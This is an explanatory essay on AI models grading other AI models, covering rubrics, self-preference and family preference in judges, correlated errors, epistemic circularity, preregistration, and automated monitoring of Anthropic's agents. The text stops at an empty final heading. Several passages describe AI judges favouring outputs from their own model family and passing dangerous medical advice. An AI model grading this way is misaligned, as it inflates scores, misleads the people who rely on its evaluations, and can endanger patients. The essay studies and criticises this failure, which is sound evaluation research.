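# When AI systems grade AI systems: circular evaluation and criteria fixed from outside

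## How AI systems grade other AI systems, and where the circularity lies

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or approves the output of an AI model, called the generator. The judge and generator can come from rival companies or the same one, and sometimes they are the same model.

Until recently people did this work. A bank testing a fraud detector compared the detector's decisions with those of human analysts, either directly or through the analysts' labels on past transactions. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, a guide for software engineers, Huyen explains why human grading is no longer enough. Experts cost too much or take too long, and AI systems outperform them on some tasks. Open-ended requests also have too many acceptable answers to list in advance. Computer code is an exception, because programmers can run it against test cases. A function for the greatest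 common divisor is wrong if it does not return 5 for 15 and 20. A criterion that a program can decide in this way is an executable check. No such check can decide whether a medical answer is safe to act on, and AI judges now do much of the grading for questions of that kind. According to Huyen, AI judges already made 58 percent of the evaluations run in 2023 on the platform run by LangChain, a company that sells tools for building AI applications.

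### What AI judges are used for

AI judges are used most visibly in benchmarks, where a judge grades a model's answers to a fixed set of questions and the total goes into a table of rival models. Their use in training is less visible but probably more consequential. In reinforcement learning, a generator produces answers, a reward function scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When a judge supplies the score, its grading tendencies shape the model being trained.

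Developers also use automated checks while their systems are running. Huyen reports that many teams show users only the responses that a judge has approved. Companies that run AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) need more checks than people could do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

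In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. According to Huyen's summary, they found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on the answers 85 percent of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, count both works among the early steps from unspoken to explicit standards of quality.

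### Three formats

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The result is relative, so one answer wins even if both are dangerous. Many judges also tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so evaluators commonly run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

In direct scoring, the judge reads one output, without a rival answer to compare it with, and returns a number for overall quality or for a named property. The property's name does not fully determine how it is scored. Huyen compares three software tools that all measure "faithfulness", meaning how closely an output keeps to the material supplied with the question. The first asks the judge for a score from 1 to 5, the second for 0 or 1, and the third for a yes or a no, each with different instructions. The same answer could get a 3 from the first, a 1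 from the second and a "no" from the third. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field that has not yet been peer reviewed, attributes the problem to underspecified prompts, which leave the real criteria inside the judge model, where nobody can read them.

For a rubric verdict, the judge works through a written list of criteria and decides whether an output meets each one. Chen and colleagues call such rubrics "atomic", as opposed to "analytic" rubrics, which grade each quality on a scale. They class HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, as atomic. A judge can also follow a rubric while comparing two answers. Rubrics are well suited to the proposal to fix criteria from outside because people can freeze, publish or dispute them one line at a time.

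### One grading run, step by step

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father can take ibuprofen for a headache. He hit his head yesterday, and he takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding, suggests paracetamol, and tells her to keep an eye on him for a few days. The advice about painkillers is sound, but waiting is dangerous because a headache after a head injury in someone on warfarin can mean bleeding inside the skull. He needs to see a doctor the same day. A model from the same family as the chatbot then grades the answer.

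The run starts with writing the criteria. A doctor might write four: the answer warns against ibuprofen, sends the father for medical assessment the same day, names a safer painkiller, and uses plain language. If a model from the generator's family drafts the list instead, its criteria reflect the same idea of a good reply to a question about painkillers. Whatever made the generator miss the head injury can make the drafting model miss it too, and the list then omits same-day assessment.

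Next the generator produces its output, where its habits are to be expected, such as a warm opening, bullet points and a closing offer of further help. They don't harm the grading as long as the judge gives no credit for them. But if the same judge rewarded earlier versions of the generator during training, the two models are less independent, because the generator has already learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

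Then the judge applies the criteria. It has to decide whether "keep an eye on him for a few days" meets the criterion about same-day assessment. The advice plainly fails, but a judge from the same family as the generator can still pass it for either of two reasons. The first is favouritism, since, as Huyen notes, the mechanism by which a model computes a likely response also gives that response a high score. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above their quality, and family preference is the same tendency towards models of its own developer or lineage. Researchers have measured both. The second is a shared gap in knowledge, which can mislead the judge without any partiality. Judge and generator may have learned from much the same text and lack the same information about warfarin and head injuries, in which case the judge would pass the same bad advice from an unrelated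 model. Mistakes that two models share more often than their accuracies alone would predict are called correlated errors. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports that judges tend to score models with similar errors more highly.

The difference has practical consequences. Hiding the author's identity might reduce favouritism, but it would do nothing for a gap in medical knowledge.

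After that, someone has to combine the verdicts. The usual formula, which *The Rules of the Game* sets out, is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is the verdict on a line (1 for met, 0 for failed, though the survey also allows values in between) and *w* is the line's weight. If the doctor gives the ibuprofen warning a weight of 3, same-day assessment 5, and the remaining two lines 1 each, the same answer can get very different scores, depending on which part of the grading the family's habits affect.

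| What happens in the run | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's lines and weights, correct verdicts | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Doctor's lines with equal weights, correct verdicts | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Doctor's lines and weights, judge wrongly passes "same-day assessment" | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| A model writes the list and leaves that line out | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

The two perfect scores look identical from outside. A doctor who goes through the record can find a wrong verdict and dispute it, but a missing line doesn't appear there at all. Equal weights raise the score by half even when every verdict is correct, though they look neutral. Some evaluators instead give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. *The Rules of the Game* calls this implicit aggregation and notes that it hides how much each line contributed.

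The last step is to check the judge. The evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with reference verdicts, which are taken as correct and may come from a program, a human expert or a panel. If the doctor grades a sample of answers herself, the comparison can reveal the error about same-day assessment. If a larger model of the same family supplies the reference verdicts, it may well approve the same advice, and the two models will then agree on a mistake. Adding another model to check the larger one raises the same doubt about the added model.

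Even checking a judge against a human can mislead when the result is a single figure. A judge that gets the three easy lines right every time and always passes the line about assessment would agree with the doctor on 75 percent of lines for answers like this one. If the rubric had ten lines and the judge still got only that one wrong, agreement would be 90 percent, although every error would favour the generator and fall on the line that could save the patient. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent by putting worked examples in the prompt but, as Huyen reports, conceded that a consistent judge may repeat the same mistakes.

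### When, who and what

The remedy under discussion is to use externally fixed criteria, which someone other than the models involved sets before anyone sees the outputs. This definition specifies when the criteria are set and who sets them, but not what applies them. A rubric can therefore meet the definition even when a model closely related to the one that produced the outputs decides whether each criterion is met.

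An evaluation can get any one of these right and the other two wrong. Suppose a model from the generator's family drafts the medical rubric, the team locks it before the generator answers, and a related model grades the answers. The timing is right, as in a clinical trial whose investigators register their hypotheses before collecting data, but the rubric already lacked the line about same-day assessment when the team locked it.

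Suppose the doctor writes the criteria after reading fifty of the generator's answers, and a model related to the generator applies them. The criteria have an independent author, but the answers have still influenced them. After fifty neat discussions of painkillers, she may write a rubric about painkillers, or she may notice what all fifty lack and write about that. In both cases, the grades still come from a model related to the generator.

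Grading can be circular even when the grader is impartial. Suppose a model writes a rubric from the answers being graded and gives it to a nurse who has no stake in the result. She may apply it scrupulously, but the criteria still depend on the answers. A program in her place would have the same problem. A script that searches for the word "paracetamol" doesn't favor any model family, but it would pass a dangerous answer that contains the word.

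Arrangements like these are in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics written by experts, by language models, and by both together. *The Rules of the Game* sorts the ways of generating rubrics into four groups, two of which deliberately don't fix the criteria in advance. Contrastive generation derives criteria from pairs of better and worse answers, and online generation keeps changing them during training as the generator's outputs change. Their designers chose these methods mostly because criteria drawn from real outputs pick up differences that a generic list misses. Still, knowing that an evaluation used a rubric doesn't answer any of the three questions.

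The judge applying a criterion can also change. Huyen imagines an application whose coherence score rises from 90 percent one month to 92 percent the next. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have corrected a typo in the judge's prompt and made the judge more lenient. A criterion with fixed wording can be applied consistently only if the judge and its instructions also stay the same.

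### Anthropic's index of its own automation

A current case shows how the three answers can differ. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The headline number, which Campbell (2026) reported on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, came from the first of these measurements.

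Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research work using a prototype index, which Mint describes as based on internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. The scale comes from Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

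Epoch AI, an outside organization, wrote the scale, but Claude applies it to rate how much Claude did. It is harder to say when the criteria were fixed. Epoch AI's levels are general, so whoever runs the rating must still decide what counts as "most of a task" in a thread of Slack messages, and that decision determines much of the standard used in practice.

The 26 percent figure is sensitive to errors by the judge, because close to two-thirds of the work sits at AL3, one level below the threshold for work that Claude leads. As a hypothetical example, if the judge had promoted one in ten true AL3 items to AL4, the real share of work that Claude leads would be about 19 percent. The judge could also have rated some items too low, if the records understate what agents did unprompted. Constant leniency could hardly explain the rise from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent on its own, because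 it would have inflated February's figure too. This assumes that the same judge rated both months with the same instructions. People could check the judge's accuracy by rating a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, has since investigated whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any acceleration AI explained. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined company data and interviewed staff, and it estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year. That estimate supports the general picture of AI doing more of the work, but it does not establish whether 26 percent is the right number for August. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.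 Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

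## The view that the circularity can be managed but not removed

Some writers think evaluators can limit the harm from circular grading but cannot remove the circularity, because they doubt that any arrangement of models can establish that its own standards are sound. Ashita Orbis' *AI Evaluating AI*, an essay on a personal blog, calls the problem manageable but not solvable. It draws on Orbis' work with DSPy, a software framework that searches automatically for better prompts. Orbis' program scored each candidate prompt by comparing its output with reference answers, and Claude models had written both. Orbis reports that the new prompts did better on test questions kept out of the search, but the standard of "better" still came from Claude. If the reference answers were too wordy, the search would favour prompts that produce wordy answers, and the higher scores would look like progress.

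### Why a source cannot vouch for itself

Philosophers worked on the same difficulty long before language models existed. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest method is to check its track record. One person looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside, and another person checks. If 97 percent of a large sample of such beliefs turn out true, perception seems reliable. This argument doesn't simply assume its conclusion, which isn't among the premises. But the checker also found out about the goldfinch by looking, so every premise depends on the faculty under test. Alston called this epistemic circularity. Sending someone else to look, he wrote, "hardly changes the logic", and a camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph.

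Alston saw some value in such arguments. If perception is in fact reliable, the beliefs about goldfinches are justified, and a person who reasons from them can reach a justified belief that perception is reliable. But the argument cannot convince someone who really doubts perception, since that person won't accept the premises. It also can't separate good sources from bad ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts Alston's later point that a crystal-ball gazer can defend the ball with an argument of the same form.

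The encyclopedia also describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She compares the gauge's reading with the amount of fuel in the tank, which she knows only from the gauge. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is accurate. An evaluator who tests an AI judge against reference verdicts from that same judge would also find perfect agreement.

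Michael Bergmann calls circularity of this kind malignant when a person seriously doubts the source, or ought to, and benign when there is no such doubt. In his example of the malignant kind, which Bondy and Delaplante (2011) reproduce in *Against epistemic circularity*, one juror doubts a witness called Hank. Another juror mentions having overheard Hank claim to be trustworthy, and the doubter is satisfied. Bergmann explains in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that this reasoning fails because serious doubt about a source removes the support from everything the source produces, including anything someone might use to argue that it is reliable.

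Asking a second, related model is a case of this kind. Suppose an evaluator distrusts the judge that passed "keep an eye on him for a few days" in the case of the father on warfarin, and her distrust comes from the judge's origins. She asks a larger model from the same family, and it passes the answer too. The larger model largely shares those origins, so she has the same reason to doubt it. Until she has separate grounds for trusting it, its agreement doesn't independently confirm the verdict. Ashita Orbis reaches the same conclusion about asking one Claude to check another.

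How much a second model from the same family helps depends on what the evaluator doubts. If the evaluator were only worried that the judge had misread a long transcript, a second model might well settle the question, because it wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake.

A check can lose its value by degrees, although Bergmann's categories make this sound all or nothing. Suppose that 20 percent of the answers a judge passes are bad, and that a second model approves 95 percent of the good ones. If the second model also approves 20 percent of the bad ones, its approval lowers the chance that an answer is bad from 20 percent to 5 percent. If the two models have correlated errors and the second approves 90 percent of the bad answers, the chance falls only to 19 percent. The correlated model also agrees with the judge more often, 94 percent of the time against 80 percent, so the nearly uninformative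 check can look more reassuring to the evaluator.

Bondy argues that doubt doesn't make the difference, since even a juror who never doubted Hank would get no reason from Hank's word to think him reliable. Delaplante and a colleague reply that if Hank said he was bad at giving directions, a listener would trust his directions less, so a claim to be good at them might count for a little. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially illegitimate about using a questionable source to evaluate itself. The dispute may not matter much for AI judges, because researchers have measured self-preference in them, which gives grounds for doubt, and even Hank's defenders don't claim that his word alone is enough.

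Self-examination can still be of some use. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that a rich body of testimony, read critically, can help to assess the witness who gave it. An evaluator can similarly look for contradictions among a judge's verdicts, for example by running each comparison in both orders. This test needs no outside reference, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

### What a judge cannot tell apart

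*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, preprint, October 2026) gives part of this view a mathematical form by treating an evaluator as a way of sorting inputs into classes. It has a single author and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Let *P* be the map that takes each input to whatever evaluator *A* registers of it, which Mahran calls the percept. Two inputs *s* and *s′* are equivalent for *A* when their percepts are the same:

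$$s \equiv_A s' \iff P_A(s) = P_A(s')$$

The classes of equivalent inputs make up the evaluator's partition. Mahran assumes that an evaluator's response to an input depends only on the percept. Any verdict then has the form *f(s) = g(P(s))*, where *g* is a rule that turns percepts into verdicts. Inputs in the same class have the same percept, so *g* must return the same verdict for all of them, however good a rule it is.

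Take four answers to the question about the father who hit his head, and a judge that registers only the advice about ibuprofen.

| Answer | Ibuprofen | Head injury | Judge's class | Correct verdict on "same-day assessment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warns against it | See a doctor today | A | Met |
| 2 | Warns against it | Wait a few days | A | Failed |
| 3 | Allows it | See a doctor today | B | Met |
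| 4 | Allows it | Wait a few days | B | Failed |

On the line about same-day assessment, this judge can only pass all four answers, fail them all, pass class A alone or pass class B alone. Each option gets exactly two of the four answers right. On the line about ibuprofen, it can get all four right. Even if the doctor worded the line about assessment perfectly before any answer existed, a judge with these two classes could not apply it.

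A respectable average can easily hide the defect, because the four answers won't be equally common. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are like answer 1, 10 like answer 2, 10 like answer 3 and 20 like answer 4. The judge does best by passing class A and failing class B, which makes it right 80 times. But it also passes all ten answers that warn against ibuprofen and then tell the daughter to wait. The result doesn't show these errors, since a pass, as Mahran notes, does not show whether the evaluator could draw the distinctions that the task required.

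Adding more judges with the same two classes, even twenty of them, changes nothing. Adding a judge that registers only the advice about the head injury would help, because it and the first judge together separate all four answers, which neither does alone. Mahran presents such combinations as a partial way around the limit. The added judge has to separate the answers that the first one merges, though. One that only distinguishes answer 4 from the other three would leave answers 1 and 2 merged.

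Someone must then establish that the panel draws every distinction that matters, but that person can test only for distinctions they draw themselves. Certifying that person would take a sharper evaluator, whose own limits would also need certifying. Mahran applies this argument to humans as well as language models and concludes that the regress has "no privileged end point".

The lemma is correct but close to trivial, and it constrains real judges less than the example suggests. A model that can copy out an answer word for word must register everything that distinguishes that answer from others, so by Mahran's definition its classes are as fine as they can be, whatever it understands. Most current models could copy out answers 1 and 2, so the strict lemma allows them to give the two answers different verdicts. If they still pass both, the difference probably had no effect on the verdict.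 Redefining the percept as whatever the verdict depends on makes the example hold, but the example then describes the failure without explaining it. The lemma also doesn't cover favouritism, since a partial judge can see the difference and pass both answers anyway. Mahran allows the evaluator to be the model together with its prompt, so adding the doctor's line to the prompt creates a new judge. An experiment is needed to find out whether the new judge separates answers 1 and 2.

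The regress is also limited in scope. Only an evaluator who misses nothing could certify that a judge misses nothing, but a doctor who knows that answers 1 and 2 differ can reveal a fault by submitting both and getting the same verdict twice. Nobody has to certify her knowledge of the rest of medicine first. People can therefore manage the circularity by finding and repairing particular faults, even if they never obtain a general guarantee.

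### Does the argument prove too much?

Ashita Orbis compares the problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the second of which shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if its rules can be listed mechanically and it can express enough arithmetic. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same result, then turns to Alan Turing's work on extending such systems. In that work, adding a new axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always correctly decide which extensions to accept.

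The comparison with Gödel's theorem is only an analogy, as Ashita Orbis concedes in calling it "structural, not formal". The theorem concerns what follows from a set of axioms, whereas a judge's decision that an answer recommends same-day assessment is an empirical claim about a text. The theorem does not prevent a doctor from checking a sample of these decisions and estimating that 4 percent are wrong. Even in mathematics, a system's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the system, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

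A more serious difficulty is that human judges are in the same position. Doctors learn from overlapping textbooks and check one another's work by shared standards. Alston's argument was originally about human perception. If a source could give knowledge only after someone had shown it to be reliable, and showing this required knowledge from some source, then nobody could know anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this puzzle, the problem of the criterion, to the ancient sceptics and describes it as still unsolved. Because the argument would rule out all knowledge, it gives no particular reason to distrust AI judges.

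Ashita Orbis accepts that human grading moves the circularity elsewhere but doesn't remove it. The essay also considers the pragmatist's point that strong AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. It answers that agreement measures conformity to human preferences, not access to the truth. That's right, but it applies just as much to a human judge whose only credential is agreeing with colleagues.

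The case against AI judges therefore has to rest on what is particular to them. The essay lists three differences: an optimiser that runs for thousands of rounds amplifies a bias quickly, nobody can fully describe what training data two models share, and models get feedback from the physical and social world only through text. The third claim is too sweeping, because an agent that runs its own code gets feedback on whether the code works. The other two are good reasons for doubt, but developers could change both by stopping the optimisation sooner and disclosing their training data.

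Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that source, and he thought perception and memory were plausible examples. An AI judge isn't basic in this sense, because doctors can check its medical verdicts and hospital records can show what happened to patients who waited. Some circularity remains, since those checks rely on human perception and memory. But an evaluator who doubts a language model usually has no comparable doubt about her ability to read a chart, so the remaining circularity is benign on Bergmann's distinction.

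### Anchoring the standard in human judgement

Li and colleagues respond to the regress by arguing that people must supply the reference point. They use "anchor" for any point where trusted information or a human-authorised standard enters an AI system from outside. Their central result resembles Mahran's lemma. Suppose a monitor reads only a system's internal record, and that record could be the same whether the system kept to its goal or drifted from it. The monitor must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

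They illustrate this with a bibliography. An entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker cannot tell from the citing document alone and has to search the literature. Li and colleagues cite a count that found about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026 referred to a work that does not exist.

The example supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The checker lacked information from outside the document, which a program could get by querying a library catalogue. Li and colleagues agree that people can automate such checks. They argue that people are indispensable for authorising and revising the goal, and they limit this claim to AI systems that serve human purposes. The restricted claim is hard to deny, but partly because they define success as meeting a standard that a person or institution has set, which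 already requires a person or institution to have set one.

This settles who has the authority to set a standard, but not whether the standard is accurate. A hospital can partly decide how much risk to accept after a head injury when emergency departments are crowded, but it can't decide whether warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. If it approved a rubric without the line about same-day assessment, the rubric would be dangerous despite having proper human authority.

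How much protection an anchor gives also depends on how reliable it is, as the paper's own mathematics makes clear. Li and colleagues treat a long task as a chain of units. Each unit is correct with probability at least *p*, provided the earlier ones were. If the chance of a faultless stretch must be at least *τ*, the longest stretch allowed between two checkpoints is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

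With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5 this comes to 13 units, so a task of 100 units needs eight checkpoints. If each checkpoint repairs a faulty stretch with probability 0.99 and never spoils a correct one, the risk that at least one checkpoint leaves an error standing is at most about 4 percent. With a repair probability of 0.90, the limit rises to about 33 percent. Finding out which repair probability is closer to the truth requires comparing the checkpoints' decisions with correct ones, which brings back the problem of where correct verdicts come from.

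### How thermometers earned trust

The makers of early thermometers had no correct readings to start from either, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced degrees is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test this, an experimenter needs to know the true temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer he already trusts, and nobody had one. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between, and there was no trusted third instrument to check them against.

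People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust thermoscopes, which showed warming and cooling without a numbered scale, because these mostly agreed with touch in obvious cases. Then they used thermoscopes to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermoscope in the water stays at the same level, so it made sense to trust the thermoscope. Numbered thermometers later refined what thermoscopes had shown. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

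In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault devised a way to test thermometers without assuming a true temperature scale. He built thermometers of a single type, varied their construction and checked whether they agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them. The test proved that some of the mercury thermometers were wrong, but it didn't prove that the air thermometers were right.

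Evaluators could treat AI judges in a similar way. They could start from a doctor's verdicts on clear cases and reject any judge that disagrees with them. On harder cases they would investigate each disagreement, and sometimes a drug reference or a patient's later history would show that the doctor had missed something. The corrected verdicts would be the standard for the next judge. Evaluators could also borrow Regnault's test by varying a judge's instructions and underlying model, and discarding designs whose verdicts vary widely as a result.

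Chang's history suggests that some judges can deserve more trust than others even if none can certify itself. No thermometer certified itself, yet physicists had good reason to trust the later ones more than the earlier ones. It is less certain that AI judges will improve in the same way. Regnault varied the glass because he suspected it affected the readings, but evaluators often don't know what their judges have in common, and judges with a shared blind spot would pass his test. Developers also train generators on judges' scores, so the outputs being graded adapt to the judge, whereas a bath of warm water doesn't adapt to the thermometer.

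The thermometer makers also changed some of their criteria. Boiling water seemed to be a fixed point until experimenters found that its temperature varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead.

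## The view that criteria must be fixed before evaluation begins

The Royal Society committee had a good reason for moving the thermometer into the steam. Had it done so because a member's favourite instrument had just failed in the water, nobody could have trusted the comparison that followed. Advocates of fixing criteria in advance worry that people who evaluate AI systems will change a criterion for a bad reason like that one, perhaps without noticing. Their argument runs as follows:

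1. Criteria written in natural language are easy to reword.
2. Anyone who has seen the results can reword the criteria towards the verdict they would welcome.
3. A judge model that helps to choose the criteria can import its own preferences into them.
4. Evaluators should therefore commit to the criteria before any outputs exist, and without the judge's help.

A small change in wording can alter the score in the example of the father on warfarin. The doctor's line requires an answer to send him for medical assessment the same day, and the chatbot's answer fails it. Suppose a developer who has seen the failure proposes "recommends appropriate monitoring" as a more general wording. The chatbot's advice to "keep an eye on him for a few days" now arguably passes, which would raise the score under the doctor's weights from 0.50 to 1.00. The developer may sincerely believe that the new line is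 better. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, warns of this hazard in evaluation generally and considers it especially serious for language models, because most of the criteria are in ordinary prose. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, notes that the people who decide whether a detector is ready for live use are usually the ones who built it and want it to succeed.

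The premises support two different rules. Criteria are easy to reword, and a welcome result can tempt people to reword them, which are reasons to fix the criteria early. The risk that the judge's preferences will enter the criteria is a reason to keep the judge out of the drafting, however early that happens. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument for fixing criteria early without having a view on who should write them.

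### Preregistration in science and in language-model research

The idea comes from experimental science, where researchers call it preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) introduces the problem of p-hacking with the example of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell, which reported that larger plates made people overeat and that cartoon stickers made children eat more apples. Investigators later found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until a significant effect appeared. This practice is named after the p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Journals retracted eighteen of the lab's papers, and Wansink resigned.

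In a preregistered study, the researchers commit to their hypotheses, outcome measures, exclusion criteria and analysis plan before they collect data. They can't tune the analysis to the results because the data don't exist yet. Some software engineering conferences go further with registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's protocol before there are any results. Wu notes that the Mining Software Repositories conference has had a registered reports track since 2020.

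In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for research on language processing, and Søgaard and colleagues joined the debate in 2023. Zhu and Zhang cite both in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) and say that completed examples are still rare.

Supporters of this view can cite a study with a disappointing result. Wu put an AI judge into live operation to catch fabricated output from a software system, and it raised no alarms in twelve days. Wu could easily have reported that the judge made no false accusations, but the analysis plan had ruled this out in advance. Wu instead reported the judge's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined, because there were no alarms to divide by.

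One objection to preregistration is that a language model is always available, so a researcher can try a hundred prompts privately, find one that gives the desired answer and then "preregister" it. They could also register many plans and mention only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues reply that this is possible in any field and that registries have partial defences. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

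Another objection is that much research on language models is exploratory, and researchers who plan a study before looking at any outputs may ask the wrong question. This is a good reason not to require preregistration of every study, but a weaker reason not to preregister the final test, because researchers can explore freely first, as long as they fix their plan before the run they present as confirmation.

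### What a commitment contains

Suppose the doctor's hospital wants to commit to its evaluation of the chatbot. It starts with the criteria, which means the exact wording of every line, the weights, the formula that combines the verdicts and the score the chatbot must reach. If the hospital leaves out the weights, it can still raise the score from 0.50 to 0.75 afterwards by making them equal.

Next it records the judge's full prompt and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and whether the judge reads answers singly or in batches. These details can greatly affect the results. Thomas and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or an AI. It labelled none of them as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 13 when it read them ten at a time.

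The hospital then names the exact versions of the generator and the judge. Zhang's software checks the version that the provider returns with every response and stops if it differs from the planned one. But the same named version can still give different results. Zhu and Zhang sent a judge 100 requests, each to rank ten candidates, and sent the same requests to the same named model at least 24 hours later. Only 78 rankings stayed the same, although nothing in the provider's recorded metadata had changed. In a follow-up, the typical rate of agreement was 80.5 percent within a day and 80 percent across days, so the delay didn't explain the differences. The pattern fits a known effect of shared servers, which process many customers' requests in batches whose size slightly alters the arithmetic.

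When a judge varies this much, the hospital must decide in advance how many times it will grade each answer, how to combine the verdicts, and how to measure stability. In Zhu and Zhang's test, 78 percent of the rankings matched completely, 95 percent had the same candidate in first place, and 98.6 percent of the pairwise orderings agreed. Someone who chose among these figures afterwards could describe the same judge as unstable or almost perfectly stable.

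Exclusion rules determine how to handle a refusal, an unreadable verdict or a technical fault. Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid output once, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded all of a model's results if more than half were invalid. Wu's rules excluded the first day of live operation, which Wu calls the most tempting day to include, because the log still lacked the field that assigned days to phases.

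The hospital can publish a hash of the plan to prove that the plan hasn't changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. Publishing only the hash also lets the hospital commit to a rubric without revealing it to a developer who might train on it. A hash doesn't show when the file was written, so the hospital also needs a date from an independent party, such as a public registry.

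Finally, the plan needs a rule for amendments. If the doctor realises after twenty answers that the rubric should also require a list of emergency symptoms, she can add that requirement in a second version. Under Zhang's rule, the second version gets its own hash, anything published under it flags the change, and the first version stays on record for the answers graded under it. Wu also appends amendments and leaves the original text unchanged.

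### Sealed criteria in imaginary physics

Zhang used this procedure to test whether models can reason about physics they haven't memorised. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked in three worlds with different physical laws. In the first, force produces velocity instead of acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent a second. The models read everyday descriptions of events, inferred rules, restated them in usable form, predicted new cases and reviewed their own work. Each model made five attempts per world, and a Claude judge and a GPT judge graded every stage.

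Before producing any data, Zhang put the predictions, criteria, prompts and judging scripts for each world into one file, recorded its SHA-256 hash and tagged it in Git, a system that keeps a history of changes. A program recomputes the hash at every change and blocks the change if the two hashes differ. Someone could still alter both the file and the recorded hash, but the Git history would show it.

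The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. The sealed file also preserved a wrong prediction that would otherwise have been easy to misremember. Zhang had expected models in Decay World to fail most often by inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, that was draining away, but only one of the eight attempts that failed at the first stage did so.

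When Zhang finds a flaw after running an experiment, the stated policy is to issue a new version and leave the old file unedited. The lock prevents silent changes but leaves the researcher free to try again. The published figures for the first two worlds come from second rounds, for which Zhang had added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, with links between them. Pass rates rose in both worlds. Zhang locked and disclosed both rounds, so this was not improper, but a reader who heard only that the study locked its specification before producing data might take 6 of 15 for the result of a first attempt.

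### Eleven configurations and a model that did not exist

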